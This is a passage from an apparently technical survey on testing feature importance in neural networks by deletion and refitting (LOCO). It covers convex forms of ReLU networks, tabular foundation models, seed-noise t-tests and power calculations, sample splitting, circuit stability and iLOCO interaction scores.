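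The time saving over full retraining was smaller than Gao and colleagues' results might suggest. Sun and Raskutti used both a warm start and full retraining to compute Shapley values for ten variables. A Shapley value averages the benefit of adding a variable over all possible sets of the others, so computing it requires many refits. For a neural network, the warm start took 2.98 hours and retraining took 5.44 hours. For boosted trees, the times were 57 and 154 seconds.

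They also tested the confidence intervals on 100 simulated datasets at each of several correlations. For neural networks, coverage was close to the intended 95 percent except when the two predictors were perfectly correlated, where it fell sharply. In that case the deleted predictor's true importance is zero, and the theory behind the intervals does not apply. This seriously limits their use for testing whether a variable is dispensable, because a variable that the best predictions don't need has an importance of exactly zero. Sun and Raskutti recommend using separate data for the full and reduced models in that case.

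Refitting with less computation does not solve the problem of redundant variables either. Sun and Raskutti applied the method to 7,384 hourly records from a gas turbine in Turkey, using nine sensor measurements to predict nitrogen oxide emissions. Deleting any one measurement made little difference because the measurements are highly correlated. Turbine inlet temperature ranked first by Shapley value, which shares credit among related variables.

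### Exact convex forms of two-layer networks

For one type of network, a refit can be convex without freezing or approximating anything. Mishkin and Pilanci (2023), in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*, study networks with a single layer of hidden ReLU units, which predict

Σᵢ wᵢ max(0, uᵢᵀx).

The vector uᵢ contains the input weights of unit i, and wᵢ is the unit's output weight. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty of (λ/2) Σᵢ (‖uᵢ‖² + wᵢ²), where ‖uᵢ‖ is the length of uᵢ.

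The problem is not convex, partly because each unit's input and output weights multiply each other. Earlier work by Pilanci and Ergen found an equivalent problem that is convex. Each hidden unit is on for some training cases and off for the others, and once this pattern is fixed, its contribution is a linear function of the combined weights vᵢ = wᵢuᵢ. The researcher can therefore turn the network into a regression:

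1. List every on/off pattern that a unit could have on the training cases.
2. For each pattern, copy the input table and set the rows for the "off" cases to zero.
3. Fit one regression to all the copies together. Constrain each copy's coefficients so that a unit with those weights would really produce its pattern, and use separate coefficients for units with positive and negative output weights.

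The original penalty becomes λ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖, because for a given vᵢ it is smallest when ‖uᵢ‖ and |wᵢ| are equal. This is the group lasso penalty, which sets whole groups of coefficients to zero. Each remaining group corresponds to one hidden unit. The convex and original problems have the same minimum value if the network has enough hidden units, and the number required never exceeds the number of training cases plus one.

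This form removes the main weakness of a linearised refit. The regression includes every pattern a hidden unit could have, whether or not the base model used it, so the refit can find a substitute the base model never learned. To delete an input variable, the researcher can drop its column, list the patterns again and solve the new problem to its global optimum.

The convex form also helps explain failed training runs. Mishkin and Pilanci show that every point where the gradients vanish, and training can therefore stall, is the best solution to a smaller convex problem containing only some of the patterns. A bad refit of such a network is like a lasso fit that accidentally omits useful columns.

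#### Which neurons can go

As with the lasso, all networks that minimize the training objective make the same predictions on the training cases. Mishkin and Pilanci use this fact to find hidden units that a researcher can remove without raising the objective. A unit's contribution is its output multiplied by its output weight. If the units' contributions on the training cases are linearly dependent, the researcher can remove at least one unit.

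Suppose that in every training case, unit 3 contributes the average of what units 1 and 2 contribute. Removing unit 3 and multiplying the contributions of units 1 and 2 by 1.5 leaves every training prediction unchanged. If the original network was optimal, the penalty also stays the same. The procedure repeats this step until the remaining contributions are linearly independent. After that, no optimal network uses only some of the remaining units, although another optimal network might use different units, as in Ryan Tibshirani's lasso example.

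Removing a unit in this way also requires changing the weights of the others. In the example, ablating unit 3 without changing the other weights would lower the total contribution by a third, which would make the unit look important even though the network can do without it.

The guarantee covers only the training cases, and two networks that agree on all of them can disagree on new ones. For each of ten small classification datasets, Mishkin and Pilanci searched the set of networks that best meet the training objective. In eight of the datasets, the highest and lowest test accuracies they found differed by at least 14 percentage points, and by as much as 26. They deliberately used the test data in one of the searches, so these figures show how much such networks can differ, but they don't show how well a researcher could expect to choose among them. A unit may therefore be unnecessary for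 the training objective even though removing it changes the test error. The Next-Door test examines this change in test error.

#### Why this stops short of deep networks

For n training cases and data of rank r (the number of linearly independent columns), the number of patterns can grow in proportion to r(n/r)^r, which is 10²¹ for 1,000 cases and a rank of 10. Mishkin and Pilanci describe using all the patterns as intractable unless the rank is low. Using a sample of them makes the computation practical, but the solution may then be only a point where training could stall, not the global optimum.

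In a deep network, the inputs to later layers change as the earlier layers learn, so a researcher cannot list the later units' patterns from the data alone. Convex forms exist for some deeper networks, but Mishkin and Pilanci leave it to future work to extend their description of the best solutions to cover these networks.

### Refitting without training

A tabular foundation model is a pretrained network that makes predictions for a new table without updating its weights. Its input contains the cases to predict and labelled examples from the same table, which serve as training data.

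Leave-one-covariate-out inference therefore needs no weight training with these models. In the procedure that *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* describes, the researcher deletes a variable from both the labelled examples and the test cases, then runs the model again. Although the weights stay fixed, this is closer to refitting than to ablation. If the deleted variable has a near-copy, the model can infer the copy's relationship to the outcome from the labelled examples and use the copy instead.

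The study tested two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, on simulated data for which the true importance of every variable was known. It generated 50 datasets for each of 48 settings, which varied in the number of training cases (200 or 1,000), the number of variables (10 or 50) and the degree of correlation. It compared the models with the elastic net and three methods based on boosted trees, of which CatBoost generally ranked the variables best. The table shows the average rank correlation between estimated and true importance, excluding variables that were pure noise.

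| How the outcome depends on the variables | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| Only when they are positive | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.905 | 0.914 |
| Through several kinds of curve | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.210 |
| Through products of pairs | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.710 | −0.079 |

The foundation models also estimated the relative sizes of the importance scores more accurately than any of the boosted-tree methods, probably in part because they predicted better. With products of pairs, their avoidable prediction error averaged 22 and 27 percent of the outcome's variance, compared with 40 percent for CatBoost. Smaller estimation errors tend to distort the LOCO result less.

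The advantage was smaller when the task was only to pick out the variables that mattered, and in one setting it reversed. With 1,000 cases, 50 variables, a correlation of 0.9 and products of pairs, the boosted trees averaged 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2. This setting is hard for LOCO because highly correlated variables have little importance of their own.

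The comparison may also favour the foundation models. When refitted without one variable, the boosted trees kept the settings chosen for the full set, which may not suit the smaller set. All the variables followed normal distributions, so the results may not carry over to tables with categorical variables or missing values.

The procedure requires no training, but it still takes a lot of computation because the model must process the labelled examples again for every deletion. To reduce the computation, the researchers halved the number of predictions that TabPFN-3 averages, and in the settings with 200 cases and 50 variables they deleted only some of the variables. The method tests only input variables, so it cannot show whether the foundation model needs any of its internal features.

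The elastic net was the only method in the study whose refits were convex. It ranked the variables best when the outcome was linear, but its ranking was no better than chance when the outcome depended on products of pairs of variables. The global optimum is the best fit within a class of models, but if no model in that class can represent the relationship, the increase in error after deleting a variable is a poor measure of how much the variable matters.

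## From one retrained network to a valid test

Networks trained with different seeds have different losses, so comparing two single runs can't show how much a feature matters. The variation between seeds can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared ways of fine-tuning a language model. When the researchers changed only the seed, scores varied between runs by about twice the sampling error that papers usually report. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of object detection, the standard deviation over three seeds averaged 28 percent of the mean score on eight datasets. All the paper's ablation tables come from single runs, so it advises readers to treat small differences as ties.

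### Comparing groups of runs

A p-value for a deletion requires several runs with the feature and several without it. The following test is a construction that applies LOCO's comparison to groups of networks, not a published method:

1. Decide how to delete the feature, fix the whole training recipe, and choose the smallest rise in loss that would matter.
2. Train m networks with nothing deleted, each with a different seed, and measure their losses on the same held-out data. The standard deviation of these losses, s, is the noise floor.
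3. Train m networks without the feature by the same recipe, and measure their losses on the same held-out data. Call their standard deviation s₋.
4. Subtract the first group's mean loss from the second's to get the average refitting cost, D.
5. Compute t = D / √(s²/m + s₋²/m), and reject the hypothesis that the recipe does no worse without the feature if t exceeds the critical value of Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads.
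6. Report a confidence interval for D.

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.0033 and D is 0.004. With ten runs in each group, the standard error is about 0.0015 and t is 2.7, which is significant at the 5 percent level. With one run in each group, the same difference would be less than one standard error.

The test averages over seeds but uses only one set of training data, so it falls between the conditional and marginal versions of LOCO.

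If the test rejects, the recipe does worse on average without the feature, although an occasional seed might produce a good network that doesn't use it. If the test doesn't reject, there may have been too few runs. To claim that the recipe can do without the feature, the researcher should check that the upper end of the interval for D is below the smallest rise that matters.

The held-out cases are also a sample, and the t-test doesn't account for the error this adds. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced a bootstrap that covers both sources of error. It draws seeds and test cases with replacement, recomputes the average difference, and repeats this many times. The method is designed to support conclusions about a training procedure rather than a single trained network. The paper was released with 25 versions of the language model BERT that differ only in their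 seeds.

### How many runs the test takes

With m runs in each group and the same standard deviation s in both, D has a standard error of s√(2/m). A one-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects when D is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For this to happen in 80 percent of experiments, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or about 2.49 in total. Solving for m gives

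m ≈ 2 × 2.49² × (s/D)² ≈ 12.4 × (s/D)²,

where D is now the true difference.

| True difference, in seed standard deviations | Runs in each group |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 198 |

The small numbers are slightly optimistic because the researcher also has to estimate s.

*Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a language model with 5.5 million parameters from five sets of initial weights. The validation loss had a mean of 2.6283 and a standard deviation of 0.0033. Detecting a rise of 0.0033 would take 13 runs in each group, and detecting a rise half that size would take 50. All five runs used the same data order, so the full seed noise may be larger.

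For larger models, the computation required soon becomes prohibitive. Each BERT run took Sellam and colleagues about 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. A test with 50 runs in each group would take 172,800 chip-hours. A researcher who reused the 25 released models and trained another 25 without a feature could detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

Researchers often use far fewer runs. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a comparison with five seeds found no significant difference, but a later one with 15 seeds found one. In the paper's simulations, when one method's worst-case result was 1.5 times the other's, five seeds detected the difference 33 percent of the time, ten seeds 69 percent, and 15 seeds 84 percent. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) gives a similar example from reinforcement learning, where a difference was not significant with five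 seeds but had a p-value of 0.0037 with ten.

A small pilot also gives a poor estimate of s. If losses are normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation after five runs is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Because the required number of runs depends on the square of s, it could be eight times the number calculated from the pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds, which reduces that factor to about three.

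Pairing can reduce the number of training runs needed. The researcher uses each seed to train one network with the feature and one without it, then analyses the differences within pairs. The test needs about 6.2(s/D)² pairs, where s is the standard deviation of those differences, so pairing helps if a seed that produces a good network with the feature also tends to produce a good one without it. But the same seed gives matching initial weights only if the two networks have the same shape. Removing a table column shrinks the first layer and can change every later random draw, so it is better to keep the column and fill it with a constant during both training and testing.

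Pairing doesn't remove all the noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared models with 3 billion parameters with and without an extra stage of training on synthetic data, using the same seed within each pair. The effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points over three seeds, although the effect on each category of downstream task had the same sign for all three.

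*Signal and Noise* (2025) says that measuring seed noise takes too much compute for large models, and proposes using the variation between the last few saved versions of a single run as a proxy. This takes almost no extra compute, but it doesn't directly measure how much separate runs would differ.

### What to hold fixed when retraining

Guan and Tibshirani refit the lasso at the same penalty so that the two models are about equally complex. In a network, several settings together control complexity, including the width, the number of training steps, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the stopping rule.

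The network's width matters even when the deleted feature is useless. Dai, Shen and Pan (2021), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, developed tests that compare a network trained on all the inputs with one trained after replacing the tested features with a constant. In one simulation, the true relationship was itself a network with layers 64 units wide. With a target error rate of 5 percent, one version of their test wrongly found useless features relevant 14 percent of the time when the fitted networks were 32 units wide, 3 percent at 64 units and 1.3 percent at 128. Networks that are too narrow can't reach the best predictions with or without the feature, and the two shortfalls may not cancel out. The widest networks caused no problem, which Dai and colleagues attribute partly to early stopping.

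Giving both groups the same number of steps can also be unfair. Singh and colleagues' single-head transformers learned more slowly than the full network, so a short training schedule would have made the other heads look indispensable. Stopping each network when its validation loss stops improving gives it more of the time it needs, but deletion may then lengthen training instead of raising the loss, so the researcher should report both training length and loss.

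The same weight decay can penalise the refitted network more heavily than the base network. In the two-predictor regression with a correlation of 0.9, the base model's squared coefficients sum to 2. After deletion, the best single coefficient is 1.9, whose square is 3.61. Part of the measured increase in loss after refitting would come from the penalty. The researcher can choose the weight decay separately for each group, as long as she searches equally hard in both and treats the search as part of the recipe.

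#### Warm and cold starts

Retraining from random weights (a cold start) tests whether the training procedure can do without the feature, while retraining from the existing weights (a warm start) tests whether a trained network can adapt to losing it. A new network could do without the feature even when the existing one can't adapt, for example if the existing network is stuck in a state that a new one would never enter.

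Warm starts also require a comparison group of networks that keep the feature and continue training for just as long. Otherwise, any general benefit of the extra training will hide part of the damage from removing the feature. If every warm start begins from the same base network, the spread between runs leaves out the randomness in how that network was trained. A test of the training recipe therefore has to start from several base networks and compare each refit with the continued version of its own base.

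For internal features, cold starts raise a more basic problem, because the units of separately trained networks don't correspond. Masking unit 7 in 50 new networks would only test whether training works as well with one fewer unit. The researcher has to start from the trained network, or define the feature by what it does and keep new networks from learning it anywhere.

### When the true importance is zero

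The test over seeds concerns a particular recipe. A researcher may instead want to know whether a feature could improve the best possible predictions, which is a question about its population importance. The usual LOCO test would compare one network trained with the feature and one trained without it on held-out cases. Even with a large training set, this test can fail under the null hypothesis, when the importance is exactly zero.

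If the feature adds nothing, the networks trained with and without it approach the same predictions as the training set grows. The excess error on each test case shrinks towards zero, and so does its standard deviation. The test then divides the mean excess error by its standard error when both are close to zero. Suppose imperfect training leaves the network without the feature worse by 0.01 on average, and the excess errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error is 0.0032 and the ratio is 3.2, so the result is significant even though the feature is useless.

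More data can make this worse. In a simulation by Dai and colleagues with a target error rate of 5 percent, the uncorrected test falsely rejected 8.3 percent of the time with 2,000 cases, 10.9 percent with 6,000 and 19.3 percent with 10,000. For the original LOCO test, such rejections aren't errors, because its hypothesis concerns the two fitted models, and one of them really is slightly worse.

#### Adding noise

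Dai and colleagues add independent random noise to each excess error, so the standard deviation can't shrink to zero. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error rises to 0.032 and the ratio falls to 0.3. In their simulation, the noise lowered the false rejection rate to between 5.3 and 6.1 percent.

The noise also hides small effects. With 1,000 test cases, the feature's true importance would now have to be about 0.08 for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time. Dai and colleagues shuffle the feature to make it useless, then choose the smallest amount of noise that keeps false rejections at the target rate.

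The test set also has to be small relative to the training set, so that the leftover training error is small compared with the standard error. One of their rules assigns 98,336 of 100,000 cases to training and 1,664 to testing.

#### Splitting the sample

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, measure the two models on different cases. One part of the data gives v, the predictive performance with all the features, and another part gives v₋, the performance without the feature. The test statistic is

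(v − v₋ − β) / √(variance of v + variance of v₋).

Even if the two models make identical predictions, each performance estimate has its own sampling error, so the denominator doesn't vanish unless the features together have no predictive value.

The number β is the largest importance the researcher would consider negligible. Setting it to zero tests for any importance at all. A positive β avoids the problem with site 69 in the HIV data, where a large sample made a trivial rise in error significant. The split is still necessary with a positive β, because the null hypothesis still includes zero.

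Measuring the models on different cases makes the test much less sensitive, because most of the noise in the outcome cancels when both predict the same cases. In the two-predictor regression with a correlation of 0.99, normal variables, and coefficients and variances all equal to 1, X₁ has a true importance of about 0.02. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error is about 0.009 if both models predict all of them and about 0.09 if each predicts half. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that the loss of power is substantial in practice. They describe another remedy, which enlarges the variance estimate and uses a bound that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

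Deletion may not be the most efficient way to detect that a feature matters. Zheng and Raskutti (2025), in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, compare LOCO with a method that predicts both the feature and the outcome from the other features, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. They prove that the second method is more efficient in linear models. By their formula, LOCO would need about 3.2 times as many cases in the two-predictor regression with a correlation of 0.9 and a noise variance of 1. But the errors can be uncorrelated even when the feature matters, as when Y = X² + noise and X is symmetric around zero. The second method also doesn't measure how much worse prediction would become without the feature.

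### Features chosen by ablation

Few researchers would have the compute to retrain a network without each feature in turn, so they would probably ablate each feature in one network and retrain only without those whose ablation worsens performance a lot. This is sensible, because if replacing a feature with a constant barely worsens performance, the network can already do without that one feature. But which features they select this way depends partly on chance.

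Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this instability for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of a billion-parameter Llama model. They searched for each circuit in 100 resampled datasets and measured the overlap between two results as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561, at which two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72.

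The choice of method mattered even more. When one of the Llama models was tested on completing a span of years, changing two search settings produced a circuit of 10 edges instead of 28. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet reproduced the full model's answers about equally well. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

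Part of the instability comes from the network's behaviour. In GPT-2 small, the exactly measured effect of each edge often had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. All these comparisons used fixed networks, so different training seeds would add variation.

A researcher who flags features this way should not test them on the same held-out cases. If a feature looks useful in those cases by chance, the increase in error after refitting without it will probably look too large in them as well. The researcher should also leave the network used for flagging out of the comparison group, especially if it was picked for its good performance. Guan and Tibshirani's correction for selection would require repeating the whole screen many times to learn how often it flags each feature.

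#### Testing many features

If a researcher tests 20 features and wants at most a 5 percent chance of any false rejection, she can test each at the 0.25 percent level, which raises the 12.4 in the formula to 26.6. To detect differences of one seed standard deviation, she would train 27 networks without each feature and 27 with all 20 features, or 567 in total.

Using the same networks, with no feature deleted, for every comparison saves many runs but makes the tests dependent. If those 27 networks are unusually good, all 20 features will look more important. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests is valid despite this dependence. Methods that limit the expected share of discoveries that are false usually allow more rejections, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that the standard version relies on assumptions about dependence that researchers can rarely check.

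A p-value can also depend on how the researcher splits the data, so Dai and colleagues repeat the split a few times and combine the p-values. With five splits, for example, they can multiply the third-smallest p-value by 5/3 to get the combined one. They can combine p-values because their method, unlike LOCO, tests the same hypothesis about the population on every split.

### Features that are dispensable only one at a time

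Dai and colleagues give an example of redundancy in a network that recognises facial expressions. They blanked out parts of the face in 11,709 photographs, retrained the network each time, and combined the p-values from repeated splits.

| Deleted region | P-value |
|---|---|
| Left eye | 0.60 |
| Right eye | 0.14 |
| Both eyes | 0.00008 |
| Nose | 0.82 |
| Mouth | 0.0000001 |

The test finds no significant loss when either eye is missing, probably because the other eye carries much the same information.

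Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, propose a way to find such pairs. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the refitting costs of deleting each feature alone, and Δ₁₂ the cost of deleting both. Their score is

iLOCO = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂.

They interpret a strongly negative score as a sign that the features can replace each other, and a positive score as a sign of an interaction, in which the features are useful only together. The following examples assume the best possible predictions, squared-error loss, and normal predictors with mean 0 and variance 1.

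| Outcome | Relation between X₁ and X₂ | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Δ₁₂ | iLOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ + noise | Independent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| X₁X₂ + noise | Independent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ + noise | Exact copies | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| X₁ + X₂ + noise | Correlation 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 3.8 | −3.42 |
| X₁ + X₂ + noise | Correlation −0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The last row shows that the score can be positive without an interaction, since the outcome there is a simple sum. The two predictors' contributions mostly cancel, so deleting one leaves the other uncancelled and worsens the predictions almost as much as deleting both. Little and colleagues' proof that the score isolates interactions assumes that the separate contributions are uncorrelated, which is false here. A pair could also be both interacting and redundant, and the two effects could cancel in the score.

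To get a confidence interval, they train all four models on one half of the data, compute the score for each case in the other half, and use the average and its standard error. Covering every pair among 20 features takes 211 models: one with all the features, 20 without one feature and 190 without two. Repeating each with several seeds multiplies the number of training runs. They also define scores for larger groups, which researchers would usually have to choose in advance, for example by grouping highly correlated features.

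### Many small fits instead of a few large ones

Minipatch ensembles greatly reduce the number of fits. As in LOCO-MP, they average small models trained on random subsets of the cases and features. Little and colleagues use them to compute iLOCO scores without further training. To remove a pair of features, they average only the models that used neither.

If only a few features matter, most random subsets will miss them and the ensemble will predict badly. *LOCO-AdaMP* therefore trains the ensemble in several rounds. After each round, it estimates each feature's importance and samples the more important features more often in the next. It caps the sampling probability below 1 so that every feature is still left out of some models. In simulations with 200 cases and either 50 or 500 features, this method greatly improved predictions.

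The final round also gives confidence intervals without held-out data. As in LOCO-MP, each case is a test case for the small models that did not train on it, and the mean and standard deviation of the resulting differences in squared error give the interval. The intervals are hard to prove valid because every case has influenced the sampling probabilities. The proof assumes bounded outcomes and predictions, a very large number of small models, and small models that each use few cases or change little when one case changes.

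When the method removes a feature, it keeps the sampling probabilities learned while that feature was available. Rerunning the whole procedure without the feature would produce different probabilities and a different reduced model. This is similar to the choice between a warm and a cold start. The paper favors keeping the old probabilities because its aim is to explain the fitted ensemble.

The importance of a feature to an ensemble can differ greatly from its importance to one large model. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are exact copies, the outcome is X₁ plus noise, and each small model in the ensemble uses each feature with probability 0.1. About 19 percent of the models have at least one copy and predict X₁, while the rest predict zero, so the ensemble predicts 0.19X₁. Only 10 percent of the models without X₁ have X₂, so the average prediction of those models is 0.10X₁. If X₁ has variance 1, the squared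 error rises by about 0.15. A large model refitted without X₁ would predict just as well as before, because it could use X₂.
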